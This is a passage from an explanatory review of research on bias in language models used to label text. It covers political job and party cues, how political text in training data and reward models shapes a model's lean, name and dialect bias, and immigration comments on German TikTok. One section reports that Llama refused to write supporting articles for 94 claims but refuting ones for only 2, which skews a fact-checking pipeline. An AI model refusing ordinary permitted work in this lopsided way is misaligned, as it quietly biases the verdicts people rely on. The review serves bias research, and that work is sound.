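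Only the two models trained with the Tülu 3 recipe showed a reliable change. The job gap rose by about 0.8 percentage points in Tülu-3 70B (95% interval 0.3 to 1.4) and 0.9 in OLMo-2 32B (0.1 to 1.8). Tülu-3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B start from the same base model, but Meta's post-training left the gap almost unchanged, so the increase in Tülu-3 70B must come from the recipe and not from the pretraining text alone. A little over half of the increase (0.5 points) was present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning added the rest.

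In OLMo-2, post-training reversed an existing tendency. On 400 new claims, the base model leaned towards "False" about 0.4 points less for lower-status posters than for higher-status ones. After supervised fine-tuning it leaned that way 0.4 points more, and the final model 0.5 points more. AlDahoul and Zaki examined h, the internal list of numbers from which the model computes its answer. They could read the poster's job from h almost perfectly at every stage, so training had not made the model represent the job more clearly. They then subtracted the average h for higher-status posters from the average for lower-status ones and added the difference back into the model as it ran. In the later layers, this moved the base model's answers towards "True" and the trained model's answers towards "False".

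Whether this counts as more bias depends on the measure. At each stage, about 2% of matched pairs received different final verdicts. In the base model, these differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 points, and after training they were almost balanced. A platform that uses only the verdicts would get a slightly fairer labeller, while one that ranks posts by probability would get a small bias towards higher-status posters.

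AlDahoul and Zaki also looked for an explanation in the 866,138 conversations used for fine-tuning. They found very few claims attributed to a person with a named job, and no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. Identifying the responsible data would require repeating the fine-tuning without the suspected conversations. The result also does not hold for all assistants. In October 2026 they ran 800 of the claims through seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none gave more doubtful replies to lower-status posters. Replies from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were slightly more lenient towards them.

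A secondary analysis tested the effect of party instead of job, using 552 claims on politically neutral subjects and profiles that said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing. Post-training moved Llama 3.1 and Tülu-3 70B towards doubting Republicans more than Democrats, by about 0.8 and 2.6 points, and moved OLMo-2 about one point the other way. AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that the direction of the shift depends on the base model and not the post-training recipe. Their evidence comes from three models, two of which share a base model.

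They also name several confounds. In three model families, posts from "proud Democrats" were judged false less often than posts with no label, but the models may have been responding to self-disclosure in general rather than to the party. An unlabelled profile is therefore a poor baseline. Because the claims were neutral, the analysis also cannot show how a party label affects verdicts on partisan claims, where the effect would matter most.

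### Political text in the training data

Language models' answers to political questions tend to lean left, and researchers disagree about which part of training is responsible. One candidate is the pretraining text, which Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size, taken from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sites and Reddit forums. They then scored the models' responses to a 62-item political questionnaire.

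Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. Most shifts were small, but the largest, in RoBERTa after training on left-wing Reddit posts, was from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Feng and colleagues then trained these versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. The left-wing and right-wing versions performed similarly overall but differed in how well they detected hate against particular groups and misinformation from particular sources. Only the added text varied, so it must have caused these differences. Political text can therefore change a model's labels, although ordinary models learn from a mixture of text rather than from concentrated partisan writing.

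Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. For OLMo 3, whose post-training data are also public, the imbalance was much greater in the post-training data, although political documents were rarer there.

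| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, broad web text | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Pretraining, more selective text | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

These figures also come from machine labels, and when a category is rare, false positives can make up much of what any labeller finds. On the news articles that Ceron and colleagues used as a check, the published precision and recall imply that the labeller wrongly called about 8% of the articles that weren't left-leaning left-leaning, and about 5% of those that weren't right-leaning right-leaning. Its error rate on ordinary web text must be much lower, because it labelled only about one document in twenty as political, but false positives could still make up a good part of such small shares. It also missed more left-leaning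 articles than right-leaning ones, which would make the true ratio of left to right larger. A separate count of news outlets by their known leaning found an imbalance in the same direction for three of the pretraining collections, so the imbalance is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They scored each collection on each issue as

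stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

The average correlation between a collection's scores and those of the model trained on it was 0.88. Ceron and colleagues say this isn't evidence that one caused the other. It also can't show which training stage matters, because all the collections lean the same way on all eight issues, so a model's positions would correlate strongly with nearly any of them, including ones it never saw. The rise from 0.91 for the OLMo 3 base model to 0.96 after fine-tuning is small and is based on eight data points.

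### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its finished version is a more direct way to find the training stage where bias arises. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of models from American, French and Chinese developers. Each model read about a dispute between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied which country was the aggressor and which appeared first. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, and kept only the scenarios where the model's choice switched to the other country, as it should.

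Six of the seven base models were close to neutral towards China. Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1. The three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved in its favour, though only Qwen ended up clearly favourable. With seven families, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Qwen also responded to invented country names that only sounded Chinese or English, rating "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. Telling Qwen to be neutral weakened its preference for China but did not remove it, much as telling models to ignore a party's name had not removed the party effect.

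The title claims more than the design can show. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, so they can place the change in post-training but can't say which step caused it or whether anyone intended it. Post-training also uses data. The test might also miss a preference in a base model. The base version of Mistral, for instance, gave almost no probability to either permitted answer. The size of the preference also depends on how the question is asked. When Qwen had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its choices were almost evenly divided between China and the other countries.

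These findings seem to conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found the same political direction in OLMo 3 before and after post-training. Both may be right, since one set of findings concerns domestic policy and the other foreign countries, and a model could acquire some preferences in pretraining and others later. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found both kinds of preference in OLMo 3 for non-political choices, such as naming a random butterfly.

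The researchers asked each of 4,442 questions 30 times directly and in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Preferences that held when the setting changed appeared in 9.8% of questions after pretraining and in only slightly more, 12.6%, by the end of post-training. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%, increasing at every stage of post-training. If political preferences behave the same way, a test with a single wording will tend to overstate the effect of post-training. Wording-dependent preferences could still affect the labels of a researcher who uses only one prompt.

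### Reward models and truthfulness

Earlier research had suggested that base models lean somewhat to the right and move left when developers fine-tune them. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for the cause in reward models. A reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict which of two replies people prefer, usually with the formula

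P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

A language model tuned to get higher scores from a reward model will produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including things nobody meant to reward. Fulay and colleagues used three publicly available reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, and all three gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. The preferences of the people who compared replies to train the reward models could explain this.

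To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts. They removed the little political material they found in these sets. The models still gave left-wing statements higher scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and model size. The preference was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and was reversed on taxes.

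One possible explanation is that some left-wing positions, especially on climate, are closer to the scientific consensus, so a model rewarded for accuracy will also favour people who cite that consensus. That wouldn't obviously explain the result for labour unions. Another is that the true statements and the left-wing ones share a style. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed the same lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three sets, so style explains at most part of the lean. A third possibility is that the base models already associated left-wing wording with reliable text, and any training on truth brought this out. Training reward models on the same pairs with the true and false answers shuffled would help to test this.

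Fulay and colleagues chose the training data themselves, so their experiment shows that a political lean can arise without partisan judges. It doesn't show how much of a finished assistant's lean arises this way, because they didn't use their reward models to train an assistant. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's more persuasive.

The experiments suggest that different biases enter at different stages. Partisan text can bias a base model, and truthfulness training can bias a reward model. One fine-tuning recipe can reverse the effect of a job title, while another leaves it unchanged. A developer's name or a model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how the model will label a particular text.

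### Refusing to argue for a claim

Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and they can refuse to argue one side of a claim more often than the other. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system in which Llama 3.1 first writes an imaginary article about a claim. The system then searches for real documents that resemble the article, and a separate step uses them to reach a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund asked a small version of Llama to write supporting, refuting and balanced articles about each of 500 claims. The model refused at least once for 94 claims when asked to support them, but for only 2 when asked to refute them.

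Many of the refusals were for claims like "5G causes COVID-19", where the asymmetry is hard to object to. But a fact-checking system has to look for evidence on both sides before it can tell which claims are false, and if the model will argue only against a claim, the verdict is partly decided in advance. Bakke and Heggelund did not sort the claims by party, so their result is not evidence of political bias.

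The kind of article had little effect on the verdicts. It changed about half of the documents that the system retrieved, but supporting articles raised the share of claims labelled "supported" by only 4 percentage points, and refuting articles moved no verdict category by more than 0.8 points. With the system's ordinary prompt, the model refused for only 5 of the 500 claims. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the last step may rely on a few key documents that the system retrieves either way. If so, the system would be more vulnerable to lopsided refusals on obscure claims, which may have only one relevant document.

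### When a model disagrees with a fact-checker

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared ratings by 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek with PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six grades, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that they lacked enough information. Without outside help, the standard models had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Models that reason before answering did little better, while web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. Newer models have since overtaken those tested.

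When DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score was 0.90. This score is weak evidence of the models' judgement, because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict and the right article was nearly always among those supplied. The models mostly had to find the verdict and repeat it. Web search helped GPT-4o in a similar way, as almost half of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

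The low scores aren't evidence of political bias either. Choosing "false" where PolitiFact chose "mostly false" counts as an error, though two careful people might also differ by one grade. Other errors may occur because a model doesn't know about an obscure vote in a state legislature. Like any agreement score, macro-F1 doesn't show whether the errors go against one side more than the other.

Citations are similarly hard to interpret. The GPT models with web search mostly cited sources with high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences, and this remained true when DeVerna and colleagues left out PolitiFact. Dai, Cao and colleagues, in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, also found that language models consistently tend to cite left-leaning news. A preference for left-wing outlets would produce this pattern, but so would a preference for reliable outlets if their readers lean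 left. Separating the two would require comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equal reliability ratings, but those ratings are human judgements that can also be biased.

A difference between parties in the share of claims labelled false does not by itself show that a model is biased. AlDahoul and Zaki mention observational research in which assistants on social media rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. This might reflect bias, but Republicans and Democrats also post different claims. Suppose 60 of 100 checked claims from party A are false and 40 of 100 from party B, and a model errs on 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones from both. It will label 58 of party A's claims false and 42 of party B's, even though it treats both parties the same. Equal totals do not rule out bias either. If the model labelled 58 of party B's claims false as well, while still catching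 90% of the false ones, it would have to label 22 of party B's 60 true claims false, compared with 4 of party A's 40.

The fair comparison is between the model's error rates for each party, but those rates depend on the reference labels. The claims PolitiFact checks aren't a random sample of what politicians say. If its verdicts were harsher on one party, a model that copied them perfectly would show no difference in error rates, and a fairer model would appear biased. A matched-text test like AlDahoul and Zaki's needs no reference labels, but it measures only the effect of the party label. It would not detect that a model is too quick to reject the kinds of claims one party tends to make.

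## Personal names and dialect in otherwise identical texts

AlDahoul and Zaki added a profile to each post to tell the model who was speaking. Many texts already indicate this through the name in an introduction or the grammar of a dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested both cues on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, collecting more than four million judgements between January and March 2026. Changing a first name usually moved the labels by a few percentage points at most, while changing the dialect could reverse them.

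### Swapped first names

The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions, such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg inserted 200 first names, 40 for each of five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), and paired each text under a minority name with the same text under a white name of the same gender. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy, hireable or a drug user. Each matched-text gap is the share of "yes" answers under minority names minus the share under white names.

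Törnberg screened out any wording that bore on these questions, so the introductions contain almost nothing relevant to them. A human coder might have asked to skip most of the questions, but the models had to give whichever answer seemed more likely. With so little else to go on, a name should influence the answers here about as much as it would in any text.

Most gaps were small. The models called people with Black names self-disciplined 6.0 percentage points less often than people with white names, gossipy 1.9 points more often and aggressive 1.2 points more often. They called people with Asian names intelligent 4.3 points more often, sociable 4.0 points less often and confident 3.6 points less often, which resembles a stereotype of Asian Americans as clever but unsuited to leadership. They called people with Hispanic names poor 2.2 points more often. Other gaps ran against stereotype.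 For example, the models called people with Arab names angry 2.4 points less often.

Across 19 models, 39 questions and four minority groups, 116 of 2,964 gaps were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Without correction, 2,964 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 148 significant results even if names had no effect. Törnberg used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which tightens the threshold so that only a small share of the results that pass should be false positives. Most of the 116 gaps are therefore real, but the other 2,848 were too small to distinguish from zero.

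The four million judgements work out to only about 750 pairs for each model, question and group. If the two answers differ in a tenth of those pairs, chance alone can move the gap by around two points either way, so a gap of 1.2 points could not be detected reliably in any single model. Agreement between models is better evidence. Eighteen of the 19 leaned towards calling people with Black names more aggressive, although the gap was significant in only one. These 18 results are not independent, since eight of the models come from OpenAI and all of them saw the same names.

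The names are a weak point. Törnberg chose them partly with a program that measures how close a name is in meaning to phrases such as "Black American woman". The resulting list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie, Mable and Bernice, which sound much older than Madison and Emily on the white list. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect the age or social class that a name suggests. The Arab list includes Rajesh, Arlene and Alain, and these misplaced names have probably diluted the Arab results.

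### Why minority names raised hireability

In field experiments, employers have called back fewer applicants with minority names, but all 19 models labeled people with Arab names hireable more often than people with white names. The gap averaged 7.6 points, the largest average effect in the names experiment, and was significant in 12 models. Black names also raised the rate of hireable labels in all 19 models, by an average of 3.1 points, though the effect was not significant in any single model. Asian names raised the rate by 3.0 points, and Hispanic names made no difference.

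Törnberg suggests that instruction tuning has overcorrected. Name-based discrimination in hiring is easy to audit, since anyone can submit the same text under "Lakisha" and "Emily" and compare the answers. Developers may have trained against this bias until it reversed, without correcting less visible ones.

This remains a conjecture because Törnberg tested only finished models, and not earlier versions as AlDahoul and Zaki did for job titles. The pattern across groups gives the idea mixed support. Black names made "ambitious", "confident" and "self-disciplined" less likely but "hireable" more likely, which is hard to explain unless something acted on hiring alone. But a correction aimed at the best-known audits, which compare Black and white names, should have raised hireability most for Black names, and it rose more than twice as much for Arab names. The models also called people with Arab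 names more intelligent and more ambitious, which might explain part of their hireability advantage without any correction.

### The same message in two dialects

For the second experiment, Törnberg wrote each of 35 texts twice, once in Standard American English and once in African American Vernacular English. The second versions use documented features of the dialect, such as "be" for habitual actions, dropped forms of "to be", multiple negation and "gon'" for the future. Fifteen of the texts were introductions like those in the names experiment, and the other 20 were short messages expressing frustration or confrontation.

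The introductions allow a comparison between the two cues. The figures are average changes in the share of "yes" answers.

| Question | Black instead of white name | African American instead of Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 points | −68.8 points |
| Hireable | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |
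| Poor | +0.5 points | +7.8 points |

Every model labeled the dialect introductions professional less often than the standard ones, by 14.5 to 98.8 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick called 94% of the standard introductions professional and none of the dialect ones. It also answered "yes" to the question about prison for 22% of the dialect introductions and none of the standard ones.

The models labelled the frustrated messages toxic 9.1 points more often, and angry 15.3 points more often, when they were written in African American English. These are the figures that matter most for content moderation, but they come from only 20 pairs of messages. Running each model 50 times shows how stable its answers are, but adds no new messages. The messages were also already confrontational, so a small effect of dialect could be enough to change their labels. The gap might be smaller for ordinary posts.

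The models judged ten texts at a time, with the dialects mixed, so a dialect introduction could have looked less professional beside a standard one. A separate request for each text would have avoided this.

Whether the largest gap is a bias depends on what "professional" means. Törnberg argues that African American English follows its own grammatical rules, so nothing in the language justifies the lower rating. This is right about the grammar, but "professional tone" may also refer to a convention about how people write at work, and a model that has learned the convention will rate the dialect lower, as many employers would. The convention doesn't justify different judgments about intelligence, self-discipline or prison, because the two versions contain the same facts about the person.

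Some of the dialect's features, such as "-in'" for "-ing", also occur in casual writing by people of all backgrounds. A third version of each text, in casual Standard English or in a white regional dialect, would have shown how much of the gap was a reaction to informality.

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had four models, all now outdated, judge whether each of 3,000 online statements was hateful. In one condition the prompt named the speaker's ethnicity, and in another the statement was in a matching dialect. GPT-4 Turbo changed 2.3% of its labels when the prompt named an African American speaker, 8.5% when the statement was in African American English, and 10.5% when it was in British dialect. Much of the effect of dialect must therefore come from rewriting a statement in any unfamiliar form. However, among statements they had first labelled harmless, the models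 labelled the African American and Jamaican versions hateful more often than the other dialect versions.

Malik and colleagues used a small language model to write the dialect versions, which weakens the test. In one published example, the supposed British English version replaced a wish to shoot some children with talk of a good old-fashioned bashing. The label changed from "hateful" to "not hateful", which the milder wording might justify. Törnberg used only 35 pairs, but their content is better matched.

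### Anger in real tweets

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, scored 2.7 million real tweets from Los Angeles for features of African American English, then had people label the emotions in 875 of them, about half of which had many of these features. Only Black annotators fluent in the dialect supplied the reference labels for those tweets.

All four of the better-performing models wrongly labeled dialect tweets as angry at more than twice the rate for other tweets. GPT-4o mini's false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high for the dialect tweets. The rate for SpanEmo, a small classifier popular with researchers, was 60% for the dialect tweets and 25% for the others. GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often in the dialect tweets. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini further trained on community histories and folk tales, did only slightly better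 on anger, with a false positive rate 2.6 times as high for the dialect tweets.

These tweets were not matched, so the two groups differed in content as well as dialect. The reference labels come from only three fluent annotators, and usually one or two of them saw a given tweet. But those three found anger more often than the nine other annotators did, so relying on them probably didn't inflate the models' false positives for anger.

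The experiment also allows a rare comparison of models with people who don't speak the dialect. For each annotator and model, Dorn and colleagues estimated how strongly particular features were associated with the emotion labels. For the n-word, which Black speakers often use without hostility, the average size of the significant coefficients was 0.17 for fluent annotators, 0.20 for models and 0.29 for the other annotators. For compounds such as "random-ass", the figures were 0.17, 0.24 and 0.21. The models relied on swearing more than fluent annotators did, but about as much as the others. Bias would therefore probably grow if models replaced fluent annotators, but it might hardly change if they replaced the non-speakers whom most projects hire.

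Errors like these can distort research on neighbourhoods. Across Los Angeles neighbourhoods, the share of Black residents and the share of tweets that models labelled angry had a typical correlation of 0.27. A map of public mood built on those labels would show Black neighbourhoods as angrier, partly because of the models' errors.

### Classifiers trained on machine labels

Researchers can use biased labels to train a cheaper classifier. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran the classifiers on tweets in African American and Standard American English. The classifiers assigned the African American English tweets to classes such as "hate" and "offensive" more often, and had a higher false positive rate on them.

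That establishes a bias but not amplification, because the abstract reports no comparison with classifiers trained on human labels for the same datasets. Human-labelled training data already contained this bias before language models took over the labelling. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five human-labelled collections of tweets, and every one flagged African American English more often. The difference usually shrank when they compared tweets containing the same keywords, but it persisted. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on human labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive.

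Two comparisons would show whether machine labels worsen bias against dialect speakers. The first is between a classifier and the labels it was trained on, and the second is between classifiers trained on machine labels and on human labels. Suppose people flag harmless dialect posts 10 points more often than other harmless posts, and a classifier trained on their labels does so 12 points more often. Suppose also that the gap is 6 points for a language model and 9 for a classifier trained on its labels. The second classifier has increased the bias in its training labels by half, but a platform that switched from human to machine labels would still treat dialect speakers more evenly, because its classifier's gap would fall from 12 points to 9. The same two comparisons matter for classifiers trained on machine labels of immigration comments.

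Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, attribute this bias to both biased human labels and classifiers' tendency to amplify them. They use adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to recognise toxic sentences while discouraging it from using signs of African American English. This substantially lowered false positives on text in that dialect, with little loss of overall accuracy. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), describes a different approach that used GPT-3 to convert tweets from a Black-oriented to a white-oriented dialect and correct the training labels. A classifier trained on the corrected labels also produced fewer false positives. Both methods weaken the dialect cue, much as deleting a party's name weakens a political one, but dialect is harder to remove because it runs through a whole sentence.

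Telling labellers a tweet's dialect had opposite effects on people and models. In experiments by Sap, Card and colleagues, people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English. When Okpala and Cheng mentioned the dialect in the prompt, GPT-4 and Llama 3 assigned more of the African American English tweets to negative classes. People may read the swearing differently when they know the dialect, and the dialect's name may be another cue that models associate with toxic text. The model result alone can't establish that this association is the cause.

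### Stance detection and simple writing

Dialect matters less when models label which side a text supports. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested five older models on tweets for or against Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. An automatic classifier had identified 339 of the tweets as African American English, and the researchers compared these with an equal number in Standard American English, balanced by stance. They measured equal opportunity, which is the difference between the two dialects in the false negative rate for each stance.

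The average size of the difference, ignoring its direction, ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. Even these figures overstate the effect. If the 339 tweets divide evenly between three politicians and two stances, each difference is based on about 56 tweets, and a model that is right 80% of the time would show an average difference of roughly 0.04 by chance. The detailed results support the abstract's claim that models wrongly associate the dialect with opposition to Trump only for FLAN-T5, and weakly.

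The difference from Törnberg's experiment makes sense, because a tweet's opposition to Biden is usually clear in any dialect, whereas "professional tone" is a judgement about how something is written. Toxicity falls between the two because it depends on both the message and the choice of words.

Dubreuil and colleagues found larger effects for the complexity of the writing. They measured it with a standard readability score,

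206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

where a higher score means easier text. In posts from a debating site, most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the writing was simple, with a difference of up to 0.4 for Mistral. They seem to have associated plain writing with support for the drug. Only 626 of the posts were about marijuana, however, and 29% of those opposed it. That leaves about 180 opposing posts for four levels of complexity. Simple and complex posts may also make different arguments, some of them easier to recognise as opposition. The result is a good reason for a matched-text test in which the same argument appears in plain and elaborate prose.

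### Agreement with groups of annotators

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that models mainly reproduce the views of white people or of men. They used four datasets of comments and emails that people had rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, and checked how often three models gave the same label as each annotator. A model that mainly reproduced the views of one of these groups should have agreed more often with annotators from that group.

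They did not do so consistently. The models agreed somewhat more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Expressed as probabilities, where 0.50 means that a group makes no difference, the effects ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The strongest predictor was how much the annotators disagreed about the item, which Brown and colleagues measured with normalised entropy:

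entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x, and n is the number of labels. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when opinion is evenly divided. Some of its predictive power is automatic, because if ten annotators split five to five, either label will match exactly half of them. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) also found that demographic variables accounted for only a fraction of the mismatch between models and people, across five datasets with 219,359 annotations.

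These results don't contradict Törnberg's, because a model can do badly on a matched-text test and well on an agreement test. The first measures how the label changes when the apparent writer changes, and the second measures which readers agree with the label when the text is fixed.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmless posts, 50 are in African American English. A model wrongly flags 10 of the 50 dialect posts (20%) and 38 of the 950 others (4%). Black annotators flag none of the 1,000, so the model's labels match theirs on 952 posts. White annotators flag only the same 10 dialect posts as the model, so its labels match theirs on 962. The model is five times as likely to flag a harmless post if it is in the dialect, yet its agreement with the two groups differs by only one percentage point. If Black and white annotators judge the dialect posts alike, as they did in the research by Sap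 and colleagues on annotators' attitudes, the difference in agreement disappears.

The arithmetic also helps explain why Dorn and colleagues did find that models agreed more with outsiders than with fluent annotators on most emotions. About half of their labelled tweets were rich in dialect features, so errors on dialect had a large effect on the total. An agreement test can also fail by showing a difference when a model ignores names and dialect completely. If two groups disagree about which jokes are offensive, the model will still match one of them better. Hate speech labels can also depend on the group a post attacks, which neither the writer's identity nor the reader's captures.

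*From Fallback to Frontline* tested how accurately models and people could estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic, using the direct answers of at least 50 members of each group as the reference. People outside a group tended to be less accurate than its members, and the models were often more accurate than both. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

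A model can match a handful of annotators and still be far from a group's actual view. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, as an estimate of that share. Averaging four answers reduces this to 0.06, a typical error of about 24 percentage points.

A common alternative is persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as, say, a Black woman. The aim is one person's judgement rather than a group average, but the persona may bring out a stereotype. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) found in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* that models with personas showed biases, but these differed significantly from those of human annotators. Disagreement between a model's personas is therefore poor evidence of how real groups disagree.

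The models' advantage in estimating a group's view also weakened in the cases where researchers would most want to use it. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, the tested model made larger errors for smaller or more specific groups, and larger errors for Black raters' judgements than for white raters'. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would disagree on. A model's estimate is a weak substitute for asking, for example, Black readers how they would take a tweet in African American English.

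## Immigration comments on German TikTok

A comment's subject can mislead a model as much as its dialect can. A TikTok user who writes "Who opened the borders?" is attacking politicians, but a model may label the comment hostile to immigrants because it is an angry comment about immigration. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and then trained classifiers on the labels.

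The study covers comments posted between January 2024 and September 2025 under videos from six German parties, including the far-right AfD, the centre-right CDU/CSU and the Greens. Removing duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages left 277,902. Llama 3.3 70B picked out the 25,974 that touched on immigration. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 122B, both since surpassed, labelled all of these, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them. The comparison excludes any hostility in the comments that Llama discarded.

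The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy, and people also find this hard. Agreement among the crowdworkers was between 0.43 and 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha). In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), the two authors, both native German speakers who know German politics, sorted 1,000 tweets into antagonism, criticism or neither. They agreed on 74.6% of the tweets and often disagreed about where criticism became ridicule.

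### One question or two

Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two different prompts. One asked directly whether a comment was anti-immigrant, which it defined as negative sentiment, hostility, fear or opposition towards immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers "or immigration policies". The other used the crowdworkers' German guidelines and asked two questions:

1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
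2. Does it portray these people negatively, for example through hostility, stereotypes or blame for social problems?

A program then labelled the comment hostile only if both answers were yes.

For example, the invented comment "The government has had no plan for immigration since 2015" criticizes immigration policy, so a model following the one-question prompt could reasonably label it hostile. With two questions, the first answer is yes because the comment concerns immigration policy, and the second is no because it blames the government, not immigrants. The final label is therefore "not hostile".

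Hakimi and colleagues attribute many of the one-question errors to a co-occurrence shortcut. The model labels a comment hostile when it combines immigration vocabulary with a negative tone, even if its target is a politician or a policy. The reference to "immigration policies" in the prompt probably encouraged this.

The published figures give the share of comments that each model labelled hostile and how often it agreed with the crowdworkers. Error rates follow from these. If "excess" is the model's hostile share minus the human one, then, as shares of all comments,

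wrongly flagged = (disagreement + excess) / 2

missed = (disagreement − excess) / 2

Dividing these by the shares of comments that people labelled not hostile and hostile gives the false positive and false negative rates.

| Labeller of the 5,000 comments | Labelled hostile | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (the reference) | 22.8% | | |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 27% | 15% |
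| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 24% | 17% |

The two-question prompt nearly halved GPT-5.2's false positive rate but nearly doubled its false negative rate. Overall agreement still rose, from 76.0% to 82.6%, because more than three-quarters of the comments were not hostile.

Individual crowdworkers also disagreed with the majority. In a pilot where all six labelled the same 200 comments, each flagged on average about 10% of the comments that the majority considered harmless and missed about 19% of the hostile ones. These rates understate the crowdworkers' errors, because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. The model's error rates are probably too high, because 3,800 of the 5,000 comments had only one human label and that person's mistakes were counted as the model's. With two questions, GPT-5.2 may not have been much less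 reliable than an ordinary crowdworker.

The sample also exaggerates the over-flagging. Hakimi and colleagues chose the 5,000 comments so that 40% had been labelled hostile with the one-question prompt, compared with 30% of all the immigration comments. Weighting the sample to match the whole collection suggests that people would have labelled about 19% of the collection hostile. This reduces GPT-5.2's excess from 17 to about 12 percentage points with one question, and from 5 to about 3 points with two.

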